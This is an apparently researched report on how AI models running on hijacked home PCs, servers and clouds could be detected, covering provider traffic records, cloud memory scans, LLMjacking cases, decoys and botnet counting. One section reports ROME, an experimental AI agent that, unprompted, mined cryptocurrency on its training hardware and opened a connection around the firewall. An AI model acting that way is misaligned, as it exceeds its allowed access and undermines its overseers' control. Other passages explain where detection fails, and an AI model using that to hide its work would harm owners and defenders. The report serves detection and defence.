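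### What a provider can see for itself

Large providers keep flow records, but only for a small sample of packets, because recording every connection of millions of customers would be too expensive. When a program looks up a domain name, the request often goes to the provider's own server, which could log it. A growing number of households send these requests to a public service such as Google's instead, or encrypt them.

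Saidi, Mandalari and colleagues (2020), in *A Haystack Full of Needles*, tested how much sampled flow records reveal at a European provider with 15 million lines. They routed the traffic of 96 smart speakers, cameras, televisions and other devices through one home connection, then looked for it in the provider's records. In any hour, the records contained only about 16% of the servers the devices contacted. But most devices contact their manufacturer's servers repeatedly, so the missing servers tended to appear later.

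The researchers then listed the servers that each type of device used and checked which of them served nothing else. They could write recognition rules for 77% of the manufacturers. When the devices were in use, the rules detected 72% of the recognisable ones within an hour and 96% within three days. For idle devices, the figures were 40% and 76%. Applied to all 15 million lines, the rules detected at least one of the devices on about 20% of them. They detected Amazon's Alexa on 14% of lines, close to the 12% estimated from national surveys. The researchers checked for false alarms only by running a few of the devices and confirming that the rules detected no others.

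Detection by internet providers is probably the most useful precedent for finding more hidden AI models once somebody has discovered one. If an analyst examines an infected gaming PC and finds the address of the operator's server, a provider could search its records for every other customer who contacts that server. It might identify thousands of homes within a few days, without needing access to their computers. Those customers may still do nothing about the infection, as the Mirai and Conficker studies show.

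The method doesn't help anyone discover the malware in the first place, because a provider would need a sample to learn which servers it uses. Saidi's team likewise needed a sample of each device. The method also failed for some devices, including Apple TV and Google Home, because they used servers that handle traffic for many unrelated services. An operator's server might be equally hard to single out. With a peer-to-peer botnet, a provider would have only infected machines to look for, and their addresses change.

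Sampling also rules out most detectors that work at a company's or university's gateway. An active smart speaker sent more than 1,000 packets an hour, but the provider's records contained just over 10 of them, which suggests that the provider kept roughly one packet in 100. At that rate, a miner sending 22 packets a minute would leave about 13 an hour. That is enough to show contact with a known mining pool, but MineShark needed 50 successive packets to recognise mining, and a provider that keeps one in 100 doesn't have them.

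### Could a large upload give a home away?

Sampling hardly affects estimates of how much data a home sends, at least for large amounts. A provider could therefore look for homes with unusual uploads without knowing any of the botnet's addresses. The table compares the AI workloads described earlier with some ordinary household activities. The household figures are simple calculations from plausible settings, not measurements.

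| Activity | Data sent per day |
|---|---|
| First online backup of a large photo and video collection | 500 GB, once |
| Training, as in the second Pluralis run | 200 GB |
| Four security cameras, each sending 2 megabits a second all day | 86 GB |
| Broadcasting a game for four hours at 6 megabits a second | 11 GB |
| Training with rare exchanges, as in INTELLECT-1 | 10 GB on average, in bursts of 20 GB |
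| One machine in a chain running a large model | 3 GB |
| Playing an online game | Well under 1 GB |
| Small model on one machine | Up to 0.02 GB |

Only the first kind of training is large enough to stand out, and even then a simple limit on daily uploads would produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider has a million customers, and one home in 1,000 sends more than 100 GB on a given day for ordinary reasons. If a botnet is training a model on PCs in 50 other homes, a 100 GB limit flags all 50 along with about 1,000 innocent homes, so recall is 100% but precision is only about 5%.

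An internet provider could use an upload's duration and destination to help rule out backups and cameras, as a company could at its gateway. Some false alarms would remain, because file-sharing programs connect homes to one another, as a botnet training a model would. If the botnet's operator instead collected the data on a rented server, the traffic would look more like a backup.

No one could tell a volunteer in a project like Pluralis from a victim by traffic alone. The provider can settle this more easily than anyone else, because it can ask the customer. Someone who has joined a training project, or installed four cameras, will know why the line is busy. A notice could give the amount of data and the busiest hours without having to prove an infection. A household whose PC sends 20 megabits a second all night has a good reason to find out why. The Mirai trial suggests that such a notice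 should not be an ordinary email.

Watching customers' traffic for this purpose would also affect their privacy. Saidi's team warned that the records that identify a smart speaker can also show when people are using it. Data totals reveal less than a list of the servers each home contacts, so a provider could start with totals and check destinations only for the few homes that stay above the limit for a week.

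None of this works for small models running independently, the kind of AI work that suits hijacked PCs best. Even at full speed, such a model sends less data in a day than a single camera does in two minutes, so to detect it, the provider would have to know which server its text was going to.

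## Detection in servers and clouds

A hijacked server can be far more useful to someone running AI than a hijacked home PC. A server built for AI often has eight H100s with 80 GB of memory each, or 640 GB. That is more than enough for the 4-bit version of Llama 3.1-405B, which would otherwise need a dozen gaming PCs. Servers also stay on day and night, and the connections inside a data centre are fast enough for training. An operator with sole use of 125 such servers would have as much computing power as the million-PC botnet in the starting case above.

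Most hijacked servers are much weaker than this, and many have no graphics card. But even modest servers differ from home PCs in who can monitor them. Businesses rent many of their servers from cloud companies, which usually divide each physical machine into several virtual machines, one for each customer. The program that does this, called a hypervisor, can read the memory of every virtual machine it runs, so the cloud company can look for malware from outside the virtual machine that the intruder controls.

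### What a cloud company can inspect

Google uses its hypervisor to search for hidden miners. In its documentation, Google Cloud describes how the service, Virtual Machine Threat Detection, works:

1. The service scans a virtual machine's memory as soon as the customer creates it, and then every 30 minutes. The machine keeps running, and the customer doesn't have to install anything.
2. The service compares the programs in memory with fingerprints of known mining software. It also looks for telltale patterns, such as fixed numbers that mining calculations use, and takes account of processor use and the processor's counters.
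3. If something matches, the service tries to work out which program is responsible and sends the customer a high-severity alert.

A miner that the service recognises should therefore trigger an alert within about half an hour. Google gives no recall or false-positive rate, so it is unclear how many miners the service recognises. It covers few Windows miners and can't scan virtual machines with Arm processors. It also can't scan Google's Confidential VMs, because their hardware encrypts the memory.

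Google could probably adapt the scan to look for language models. Every copy of a published model contains the same numbers, so a scanner could recognise a popular model much as it recognises a popular miner. But on an AI server those numbers are mostly in the graphics card's memory, and Google describes scanning only the memory of the virtual machine. A scan that reached the card would also flag every customer who had rented a server to run that model.

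Encrypted machines may become more common in AI because providers use them for "private inference", which prevents even the company running a model from reading users' prompts. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, writes that leading AI companies are adopting the technique and that OpenAI was testing it in November. The hardware also produces a certificate of which code is running, which outsiders can compare with the published code. This makes it harder for an intruder to replace the approved software, but it may not reveal an intruder who exploits a flaw in that software after it has started.

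Cloud companies also monitor their customers' connections. Amazon's GuardDuty checks flow records and domain look-ups, and raises an alert when a server contacts an address associated with cryptocurrency. These alerts depend on a good list of addresses, and public lists missed most of the mining pools that Xi and colleagues found at their university.

The method does work when a miner uses a well-known pool. Expert Insights' *Amazon Bedrock AI Gateway Compromised By Cryptomining Malware* (2026) describes a rented Amazon server that passed requests on to commercial AI models. The security company Darktrace detected the intrusion on 12 June 2026 because the server had downloaded XMRig and was repeatedly contacting known mining addresses. KBI.Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* reports that Darktrace found no evidence that the intruder had used a publicly known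 flaw in the server's AI software.

#### When the bill helps

An intruder with a stolen cloud login can order new servers at the customer's expense. If a customer who normally rents two small servers orders 50 with graphics cards, in a country where it has never done business, the cloud company can question the order. The cost also soon becomes obvious, since at an assumed price of $3 an hour per card, a server with eight cards costs $576 a day.

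A program hidden on a server that the customer already rents usually adds little or nothing to the bill, because the customer pays by the hour however hard the server works. Any charge for outgoing data would be small. At about 9 cents per gigabyte, the 200 GB that a machine sent each day in the second Pluralis run would cost $18. The bill is therefore much more useful for detecting stolen logins than for detecting hidden programs.

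### How long intruders go unnoticed

Mandiant, a security consultancy owned by Google, investigates break-ins at large organisations and publishes yearly figures on dwell time. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for its 2025 investigations, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases of North Koreans who had obtained IT jobs under false identities.

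In 52% of the investigations, the victim first found evidence of the break-in. Outsiders told the victim in 34%, and the attackers did in 14%. An article on longform.social gives the median dwell time as 9 days when victims found the intrusion and 25 days when outsiders reported it.

Attackers mostly announce themselves when they want a ransom, and someone running hidden AI would have no reason to do so. Excluding the break-ins that attackers announced, victims found about 60% themselves and learned of the other 40% from outsiders.

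Mandiant's figures leave out undiscovered break-ins, some of which may have lasted for years, so the true median could be much longer. But the figures also leave out many short cases, since a company that finds an ordinary miner will often delete it without hiring consultants. And they cover targeted attacks on whole organisations, not cloud servers in particular.

The dwell time for hidden AI might fall somewhere between the two medians. The intruder would want to stay as long as possible, as a spy would, but a busy AI model occupies an expensive chip, while a spy's program can be idle most of the time. Intruders using Brickstorm, a program that gives spies lasting access to a network, stayed for 393 days on average, far longer than either median. Kutscher (2026) notes in *M-Trends 2026* that companies typically keep their logs for only 90 days. By the time they discover such an intruder,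 they may no longer have any record of the break-in.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) covers the second half of 2025 and shows how quickly criminals install miners. Within about 48 hours of developers disclosing a serious flaw in React Server Components, software used to build websites, attackers were exploiting it to install the miner XMRig. The report also describes thieves who stayed quietly for long periods, including a group linked to Iran that had access to a victim's systems for over two years.

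Two of Google's figures on hijacked computing differ widely, and neither shows how many cloud servers are hijacked or what share of those are found. In the 2025 investigations, intruders used a victim's cloud services to support further attacks, such as by hosting fake login pages, in 5% of cases. When Google introduced its memory scans in 2022, it reported in *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection* that 86% of compromised cloud machines were mining cryptocurrency. The 2022 figure counts individual machines, while the 2025 figure comes from investigations in which intruders were mostly after data.

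### Miners on AI servers

In 2026 researchers described several criminal groups that broke into AI servers and installed miners. These cases are useful because the servers also ran legitimate AI work, and some had the graphics cards that an operator would want for a hidden model.

The largest of the 2026 cases is PoeLLM, a botnet that had taken over more than 3,400 servers by October, six months after it began to spread. Kapko (2026), in *PoeLLM malware has assembled a sweeping botnet*, reports that many of the servers ran LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to AI models, or Ollama, which runs the models. The malware finds its command-and-control server through a poem on a public website, and the poem looks harmless to anyone who doesn't have a copy of the malware. Crowd-sourced security tools never flagged many of the servers the operator used.

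Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the network company Lumen, came across PoeLLM in June while investigating a flaw in a different product. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say*, the main thing the first 900 victims had in common was contact with a Russian mining service. The number of victims is a poor measure of how much AI the botnet could run. A LiteLLM gateway, for instance, doesn't need a graphics card, because the models run elsewhere.

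#### Image generators and chat servers

A criminal targeted servers running ComfyUI, a program for generating images with AI, for their graphics cards. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 ComfyUI servers were open to the internet, often without a password. The criminal's software searched the address ranges of large cloud companies for them. In one round it checked about 6,400 addresses, found 624 ComfyUI servers, marked 214 of them as vulnerable and recorded 97 successful break-ins. Some of these break-ins may have been into decoys, which appeared often in the criminal's logs.

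If all 97 were real and each had one top gaming card, they would supply about 19 H100-equivalents at full use. That is more than the 15 estimated for a botnet with Sality's 15,000 machines, although the operator would have to share these cards with their owners.

Censys, a company that scans the internet, discovered the campaign on 12 March 2026, apparently within days of its start. One of its systems had flagged a server at a hosting company known for tolerating criminals, where the operator had left a publicly readable folder of tools. The malware's settings listed a mining pool and a wallet, and the pool's public records showed no earnings for that wallet by 11 March but some by 28 March.

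The early discovery didn't stop the campaign. The malware hid its programs from administrators' usual tools and could reinstall itself after removal. By April the operator had released a new version that reserved the graphics card for the miner. Owners used these servers to generate images, so they would easily notice that the card was unavailable when they tried to do so.

Other owners failed to notice miners for much longer. Researchers at the news site Cybernews examined servers running OpenWebUI, a web interface for chatting with AI models. TechRadar's *Multiple OpenWebUI AI servers infected with cryptominers and infostealers* reports that 98 of the servers had no login. Of these, 45 were infected and another 33 showed signs of infection. The campaign had been running since late 2024, according to SC Media's *OpenWebUI servers targeted for extensive cryptomining*, and some miners had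 been on the servers for over a year. Compare the Cloud's *Open-Source AI Servers Hijacked with Cryptominers and Infostealers for Over a Year* adds that the researchers found 14 versions of the malware, all from one source.

Unusually, the OpenWebUI study starts from a set of servers rather than from known victims. Almost half the servers were definitely infected and still running, so their owners had either not noticed or not acted. But people who leave a server open to anyone are probably among the least likely to monitor it. The study's count also leaves out miners that other owners had already found and removed.

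#### Decoys, gateways and an earlier campaign

Akamai, a company that delivers and protects websites, caught another miner with a decoy that looked like an Ollama server. The miner used at most half of the processor and sent its traffic through other infected machines, so there was no single command-and-control server to block. An owner who monitored processor use might still have noticed it, because Park and colleagues found that measuring processor use works well against miners that take half the processor or more. The malware also contained the operator's wallet address. Akamai does not say how many victims there were.

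In August, Microsoft (2026) reported attacks on three kinds of AI software that businesses run on their servers: a LiteLLM gateway, RAGFlow (which lets models search a company's documents) and Kestra (which runs automated tasks). These programs are valuable targets because they can access data, passwords and AI models. Brandefense's *AI Gateway Exploitation* (2026) describes attackers installing miners on these platforms and stealing the keys that companies use for paid access to commercial models.

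Criminals were breaking into AI servers well before 2026. In March 2024 the security company Oligo described ShadowRay, a campaign that had been active for about seven months. It targeted servers running Ray, software that spreads AI work across many machines. In November 2025 Oligo reported that a newer campaign was turning Ray servers into a self-spreading botnet that mined cryptocurrency. More than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet, a figure that includes all possible targets, whether or not they were infected.

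| Case | Known scale | Start | Discovery | What led to the discovery | Evidence of mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoeLLM | Over 3,400 servers | April 2026 | June 2026 | Investigation of a flaw in another product | Victims contacted the same mining service |
| ComfyUI | 97 reported break-ins in one round | About March 2026 | 12 March 2026 | Tools left in an open folder | Wallet earnings at a pool |
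| OpenWebUI | 45 infected servers, 33 suspected | Late 2024 | Over a year later | Search for servers without a login | Miners on the servers |
| Ollama | Unknown | Unknown | Not published | Decoy server | Wallet address in the malware |
| Amazon gateway | One server | Unknown | 12 June 2026 | Contact with mining addresses | XMRig and the same contacts |

All five cases left evidence that a hidden language model would not, because a model doesn't use a mining pool, a wallet or XMRig. But mining led to the discovery only in the Amazon case. In the others, researchers first noticed an open folder, an unprotected server, an attack on a decoy or activity around a flaw in another product. They could have discovered AI malware in the same ways.

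Evidence of mining mattered more afterwards, when researchers wanted to know what the malware did and which servers belonged to the same operator. PoeLLM's operator moved the command-and-control server about a dozen times, but early victims still had the mining service in common. Victims of an AI botnet might have no similar link, so researchers could find one hijacked server without realising there were thousands more. The five cases are a small sample and include only operators who were caught.

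### Looking for hidden AI on a busy server

The owner of an AI server expects to see large models, long calculations and a busy graphics card. AI work is also becoming harder to distinguish from mining. *AI cryptomining network's 320,000 RTX 3090-class GPUs allegedly burn 112 megawatts* (Uko, 2026) describes Pearl, a cryptocurrency that people mine by multiplying large grids of numbers, as AI models also do. Pearl's network doesn't check whether the numbers come from real AI work, and most are apparently random. A detector that recognised AI by this arithmetic would therefore flag Pearl miners too.

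Comparing the card's workload with the server's records would be more useful. Suppose a company's chatbot receives enough questions in a day to keep a card busy for 6 hours, but the card is busy for 20. The company would need to explain the other 14 hours. This check works well if the company records its requests and knows roughly how long each one takes. If demand varies a lot, though, an intruder who used the card for only half an hour a day would stay within the normal range. A company that rents its server to others may not know what work to expect.

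Hidden work on a server that is already fully busy slows down the owner's work. Engineers who train models usually track how long each training step takes, since delays are expensive, and would probably investigate if every step suddenly took 10% longer. Memory can also limit an intruder, because programs that serve AI models often reserve most of a card's memory when they start. If one reserves 72 of an H100's 80 GB, a hidden 20 GB model won't fit in the remaining 8. The intruder would have to use a smaller model or interfere with the owner's model, which the owner might well notice.

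As on a PC, a break-in would leave traces whatever the intruder ran. Google's service also checks whether anyone has tampered with the core of the operating system, and scans disks for known malware at least once a day. But intruders don't always need malware. Bill (2026), a researcher at Darktrace, describes how some misuse Nezha, a legitimate program that administrators use to monitor and control their servers remotely. Antivirus software is unlikely to flag it.

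Lists of what each machine may run are even more useful for servers than for office computers, because a server usually has a narrow job. A second model or an unknown remote-control program would stand out even if it were legitimate. Many of the victims in 2026 had skipped much simpler precautions. Some had set no password, and the PoeLLM operator probably got into LiteLLM servers through a flaw that LiteLLM's developers had fixed in April.

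Decoys would also still work, because any program that appears on one is suspicious and researchers can examine it without knowing what to look for. The criminals behind the ComfyUI campaign attacked decoys while searching for real servers, and an operator who wanted to run AI on thousands of machines might have to search in much the same way. An operator who carefully chose a few powerful servers would be less likely to hit a decoy.

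Most of these checks fail if an intruder uses the model already on the server, as Zenity Labs found people doing with AI systems left open to the internet. The intruder doesn't have to install a program or download a model, and the extra requests look like customer traffic. An owner who keeps a log can look for requests from unfamiliar addresses or at odd hours. If the server is a gateway to a commercial model, the charges for those requests will appear on the owner's bill.

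## Known cases of AI work on hijacked machines

In most known cases of AI work on hijacked machines, the intruder uses a model that the owner had already installed and left open to the internet. Security companies call this "LLMjacking" (LLM stands for large language model). Sysdig, a cloud security company, coined the term in May 2024 to describe criminals using stolen cloud logins to run AI models at the victim's expense. Nobody appears to have documented a botnet of home PCs on which the operator installed AI models.

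### AI servers open to anyone

Ollama, a free program for running AI models, accepts requests only from the computer it runs on unless the user changes a setting. People may change it to use the model from another device. Ollama doesn't require a password, so if the computer is then reachable from the internet, any stranger can use the model.

*Silent Brothers* describes a 293-day search for such computers by Censys and SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne. They found 175,108 hosts in 130 countries.

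That total overstates the computing power available. The scans recorded 36% of the hosts only once, and some of these may be one home computer under several addresses. About 23,000 hosts, or 13%, accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. About 5,000 hosts were both capable and steadily available, with an average uptime of 87%. If each had the graphics card assumed in the starting case above and ran at the same 30% efficiency, they would supply about 130 H100-equivalents in total.

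About a third of the hosts were on home and telecom networks, and another third were with the largest cloud companies. The home computers stored more models on average but were less likely to be running one when the scan reached them. The most common model size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72% of the formats were 4-bit, so a typical file would take up roughly 5 to 9 GB.

These figures measure opportunity. SentinelLABS gives no count of the hosts that strangers had actually used.

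### A hacking tool that borrowed a model

In June 2026, Sysdig observed somebody using the model on one such server to make the decisions in an automated hacking tool (Clark, 2026, *LLMjacking evolved*). Ordinary software examined a target and sent the results to the model. The model identified the programs the target was running, suggested what to try next and searched captured files for passwords. In one version, a separate program checked whether the model's suggestions had worked.

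The first session, on 12 June, lasted about eight and a half hours. Two days later the tool ran three more sessions totalling about six and a half hours. The tool sent its full instructions with every request, and Sysdig's researchers could see the requests reaching the server, so they captured its whole design. They also saw its developer add and rewrite stages during the first day. Clark notes that the owner of an ordinary open server would see only a busier machine and an open connection.

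The tool requested at least seven models by name. Three were commercial models that Ollama can't run, which suggests that the developer had redirected the tool from a paid service to a free server. Three of the four open models had 8 billion parameters or fewer and would fit on a recent laptop, so a tool like this doesn't need a particular server or a powerful one.

All the targets were on private practice networks, so Sysdig saw no attack on a real victim. Clark accepts that the tool might have a legitimate purpose, but running it on someone else's server was still theft.

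### What decoys have caught

Much of the other evidence comes from decoys that imitate open AI servers. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* reports that three operators used its decoys to run their own tools between March and May 2026. Two ran automated security testing frameworks, and the third used a coding agent to analyse how websites work. According to Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction*, people have also used hijacked AI servers to attack live targets that belong to others, which goes further than the practice runs Sysdig saw.

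The work can also be ordinary. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes another decoy experiment. A summary, *LLMjacking* (2026), reports that intruders found the decoy within three hours and sent it 113,000 requests in a month. Some used it to extract information from documents or write fiction, and others tried to pass requests through it to Anthropic's models.

Not every request sent to a decoy is AI work. One run by the security company Symantec received more than 127,000 requests, but most came from people looking for models, trying stolen keys or searching for files that might contain passwords (Markovic, 2026, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*).

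In the summer of 2026, the Symantec decoy also received the complete instructions for an attack agent. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the agent could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. It had about 74 tools for tasks such as finding new targets, stealing passwords and controlling a botnet. The hijacked model was supposed to do the planning, while the agent's own software attacked other machines and installed miners on them.

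The decoy recorded these instructions but did not carry them out. A day later, it received a request from a different address to decode a script that would have installed XMRig, and it didn't run that script either. Symantec's evidence therefore shows what the operators wanted a stolen model to do, but not whether they succeeded on a real server or how many servers they tried.

#### Hijacked servers as a service

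Criminals can also pool hijacked servers and offer them to others. *The Coding-Agent Trap*, published by SANS ISC, a volunteer-run centre that monitors internet attacks, describes a decoy that somebody had added to a service offering "free" AI models. A real coding agent connected to the decoy and sent its session history and information about files on the user's computer. SANS ISC warned that a malicious server could have read or altered this material. The agent's user may not have known whose computer was answering.

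Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports on a marketplace called silver.inc, which researchers linked to the resale of access to exposed AI servers. These two cases are the closest to a botnet that supplies AI, because one operator can direct work to many owners' machines. However, the operator may control only the model on each server, not the machine itself. The number of servers behind either service is unclear.

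Other criminals steal logins and keys to paid AI services, so the computing takes place in a provider's data centre. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes victims with fraudulent cloud bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that a bill can reach $100,000 within minutes.

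### An AI agent that mined on its own training hardware

An AI system can also divert computing power without anyone telling it to. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME, an experimental agent that its developers were training on Alibaba Cloud servers. During reinforcement learning, ROME practised tasks by using tools and running code.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from servers being used to train an AI agent. Some connections were probing the internal network, and others looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected a faulty setting or a break-in, but the alerts returned at irregular times over several training runs. They compared the alert times with their training logs and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with the agent running code. The logs also showed that the agent had started the actions that led to the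 traffic.

The agent had used some of the graphics cards to mine cryptocurrency. In one case it had also opened a connection that could let an outside computer get around the firewall. Its tasks required neither action. The developers regard both as side effects of reinforcement learning, and do not say how much computing power the agent diverted or for how long.

ROME used hardware that its developers had given it, so this was not a botnet. Conditions for detection were also unusually good, because a cloud company was monitoring the network and the developers kept detailed logs of the agent's actions. Even without the mining traffic, the probing and the outside connection might have exposed the agent.

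### Botnets that AI helps to run

Some botnets use AI without supplying any computing power for it. ThreatDown's *CARBONATO* (2026) describes a botnet that takes over servers through Docker, a program for running packaged software, when owners leave its controls open to the internet. The malware installs Hermes Agent, a free framework that lets a language model use tools, and gives it 39 lines of instructions. The operators then send the agent tasks through the messaging app Telegram.

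Hermes Agent is separate from the language model it uses, which can run on another computer. The botnet operators' main interest in AI seems to be stealing access to it. According to the Taiwanese news report *Carbonato 殭屍網路部署 AI 代理 滲透遭駭 Docker 主機* (林, 2026), the agent looks for keys to AI services before server keys or database passwords.

ThreatDown, a security company, found the operation in August 2026 because the operators had left their software store open to the public since May. The store contained files from as early as October 2024, but some belonged to a related scheme that distributed fake cryptocurrency wallets, so the botnet may be newer than that. Carelessness also exposed the operators of the ComfyUI mining campaign.

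In July, *Russian hacker turns Gemini CLI into a hacking agent, creates small-scale botnet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a smaller example, in which a hacker built a botnet with the help of Google's AI. That model runs in Google's data centres, so the infected machines did not have to do any AI work.

### A botnet for AI, advertised but never seen

According to its seller, the Mycelium Framework, the botnet advertised in July 2026, sorts infected machines by their processors, graphics cards, AI models and stolen accounts, then gives each one suitable work. CARBONATO does not do this. Morag, a researcher at the security company Flare, outlines how it might work. Machines with stolen access to a leading commercial model could write messages aimed at executives. Machines that already run a local model could produce bulk spam, and those with only an ordinary processor could help with simpler tasks.

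The seller provided no source code or demonstration to show that the framework had been built. Flare found nothing else about it in other underground sources, and nobody appears to have reported finding it on an infected machine since. Morag thinks parts of the advertisement are exaggerated but the design is feasible, because criminals have used nearly all of its components before. Even if the framework worked as advertised, it would get some of its AI from stolen accounts instead of running it all on victims' hardware.

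Morag also writes that "deploying local language models" is becoming more common among attackers, but gives no example, such as a named machine or an infected file, so the claim is weaker evidence than the advertisement.

### Why a botnet running AI could go unreported

The known cases depend heavily on where researchers happened to be looking.

| Source | AI work | Machines observed | How researchers noticed |
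|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | Planning for a hacking tool | One server | Full instructions in every request |
| Zenity Labs | Two security-testing tools and a coding agent | Decoys | Requests to the decoys |
| Kaspersky | Documents, fiction and relayed requests | A decoy | Requests to the decoy |
| Poireault | Planning for an attack agent, not carried out | A decoy | Instructions sent to the decoy |
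| SANS ISC | A coding session | A decoy in a larger service | A real user's session reached the decoy |
| *Let It Flow* | None; an AI agent mined cryptocurrency | The agent's training servers | Firewall alerts matched to training logs |
| Morag | Several kinds, according to the seller | None | An advertisement |

Four of these seven cases come from decoys, which catch only people who search for open AI servers. An operator who infected home PCs through email attachments and installed a model on each would have no reason to contact a decoy. SentinelLABS's scans would also miss those PCs if the PCs were behind home routers or accepted requests only from the operator.

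The victims of an AI-driven attack usually can't see where the model is running, either. In May 2026, Sysdig documented an attack in which an AI agent reached an internal database in four steps. The researchers saw what the agent did, but its model ran somewhere else, which could have been a commercial service, a rented server or somebody's gaming PC. If hijacked PCs were running the models behind such attacks, investigators could study the attacks in detail without discovering the PCs.

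There are also reasons to think botnets of this kind are rare. A criminal who wants free AI can already use an open server or a stolen key, which is easier than installing models on thousands of PCs and may give access to a better model. A security company that found a working AI botnet would also probably want to announce it, since Flare published a long analysis of an advertisement with no proof behind it.

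How much the lack of reports should count depends on how likely researchers were to find and report such a botnet by now. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that one exists should lower that estimate to about 9% if researchers had a 90% chance of reporting it, but only to about 44% if they had a 20% chance. No one knows how likely a report really was, but the chance is probably low for a small or recent botnet. The miners on some OpenWebUI servers were easier to recognise, yet even they went unreported for over a year.

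Cases of criminals installing AI models on hijacked PCs may not stay rare. Owners can close their Ollama servers by changing a setting, and AI companies can cancel stolen keys. If free AI became harder to get in these ways, criminals would have more reason to use hijacked PCs, where neither measure would stop them.

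## Finding and counting whole botnets

An analyst who finds malware on one computer usually doesn't know how many others have it or who controls them. Investigators start with clues in the malware. They can then look for the operator's servers, take over the addresses that infected machines contact, or join a peer-to-peer network and query its members. Each method shows a different part of the botnet, and two careful counts of the same botnet can differ by a factor of 40.

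### From one machine to the network

Malware needs a way to reach its operator, such as a server's address, a rule for generating domain names or a list of other infected machines. Analysts look for this by running a copy of the malware in isolation and recording what it contacts, or by analyzing its code. CrowdStrike's account of the 2014 operation against the botnet GameOver Zeus describes how investigators worked out the rule that generated the botnet's domain names. They could then take over the names in advance, as defenders had done with the Conficker worm. But this analysis requires a copy of the malware, and a copy doesn't show how many machines are infected.

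A command-and-control server may show which machines belong to a botnet, because it often keeps a database of them. Some databases also list customers. ITPro's *Seized database helps Europol snare botnet customers in 'Operation Endgame' follow-up sting* describes a database that police seized from an operator known as Superstar, who sold access to infected machines. Police used the database to track down the buyers, who used the access for purposes including ransomware and cryptocurrency mining.

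One server's database may cover only part of a botnet. *Master of Puppets* (2015) presents a way to count the machines registered with a single server of the Cutwail botnet. The method worked in a laboratory test on made-up records, but adding up the counts from several servers would not give a reliable total.

A sinkhole also counts machines behind home routers, but it misses machines that are off during the count and malware that has another way of reaching its operator. Even the machines that connect to the sinkhole are hard to count. After defenders took over a version of the spam botnet Kelihos in March 2012, their sinkhole recorded more than 430,000 internet addresses, according to Sophos. But in the first few hours, it recorded more machine identifiers than addresses because some machines shared an address.

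Investigators can find the members of a peer-to-peer botnet with a crawler, a program that requests the addresses of other members from one member, then from each member it finds, until no new addresses appear. They can also add their own machine to the botnet, called a sensor, and wait for members to contact it. *SoK: P2PWNED* (Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues, 2013) compared the two methods over 24 hours in November 2012.

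| Botnet | Addresses the crawler found | Addresses the sensor found |
|---|---|---|
| Sality, version 3 | 22,351 | 912,090 |
| Sality, version 4 | 2,113 | 95,809 |
| Zeus | 63,976 | 193,495 |
| ZeroAccess, largest network | 350,436 | 443,039 |

Sality's members shared only the addresses of machines reachable from the open internet, so the crawler missed nearly all the machines behind routers. ZeroAccess members shared all kinds of addresses, and the crawler there found more than half of the addresses that the sensor did. The sensors had three weeks to get onto the members' lists before the count began but still missed between 1.5% and 13% of the machines that answered the crawler, so the best counts combine both methods. Researchers can also count one another by mistake, so Rossow's team excluded two other groups that it noticed crawling Zeus under made-up identities.

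An earlier crawl of Sality shows how much a botnet's estimated size depends on the correction for hidden machines. Symantec collected about 12,000 addresses in two days and multiplied by ten to allow for machines behind routers, which gave an estimate of roughly 100,000 machines. At the ratio Rossow's team later measured, 12,000 addresses would correspond to about 490,000 machines, though the ratio may have been different when Symantec ran its crawl.

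### Three sizes for one botnet

When authorities announced the takedown of the Sality botnet in 2026, they and CrowdStrike gave three very different figures for its size. Europol said investigators had linked more than 11 million internet addresses to the botnet and that its operator had access to up to one million machines at its peak, according to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026). CrowdStrike counted just over 15,000 machines at the time of the takedown. CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades* points out that the two larger figures describe the botnet's past reach.

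The 11 million is a total over many years, and such totals can greatly overstate the number of machines. Böck, Levin and colleagues, in *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses*, measured the error using small monitoring devices that volunteers had plugged into their internet connections. Each device had a permanent identifier, so the researchers knew the true number. Counting IP addresses gave 1.14 times the true number over one day, 2.06 times over a week and 5.12 times over 28 days.

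The error grows because home addresses keep changing. If an address lasts *d* days and researchers watch for *T* days, a machine that is always online will appear under (*T* + *d*) / *d* addresses on average. With a new address every day, a machine appears under eight addresses in a week. (The eighth comes from the fact that the count rarely starts at the moment an address changes.)

The researchers used the typical lifetime of each provider's addresses to estimate the number of devices from the number of addresses. Their estimates were 98% of the true number of devices over one day and 91% over 28 days. A common alternative is to take the largest number of addresses active at once, which avoids counting a device twice. But when the researchers simulated a survey that detected only 30% of the devices each hour, this method counted only about a third of them. Neither method shows how many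 infected devices share an address.

Sality's total of 11 million addresses doesn't show that it ever had 11 million victims. A botnet of 30,000 machines that got new addresses every day could use about that many in a year if no address repeated. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) nevertheless reported the total as 11 million devices.

The peak of up to one million machines fits better with other evidence. Rossow's sensors recorded about a million addresses in one day across Sality's two networks. Counting addresses for only a day overcounts machines by less than counting for longer does. The one-day overcount was 14% for the volunteers' devices and 36.5% for another botnet, Torpig. Correcting for it would leave roughly 740,000 to 880,000 machines, and accounting for machines that share an address would raise that estimate.

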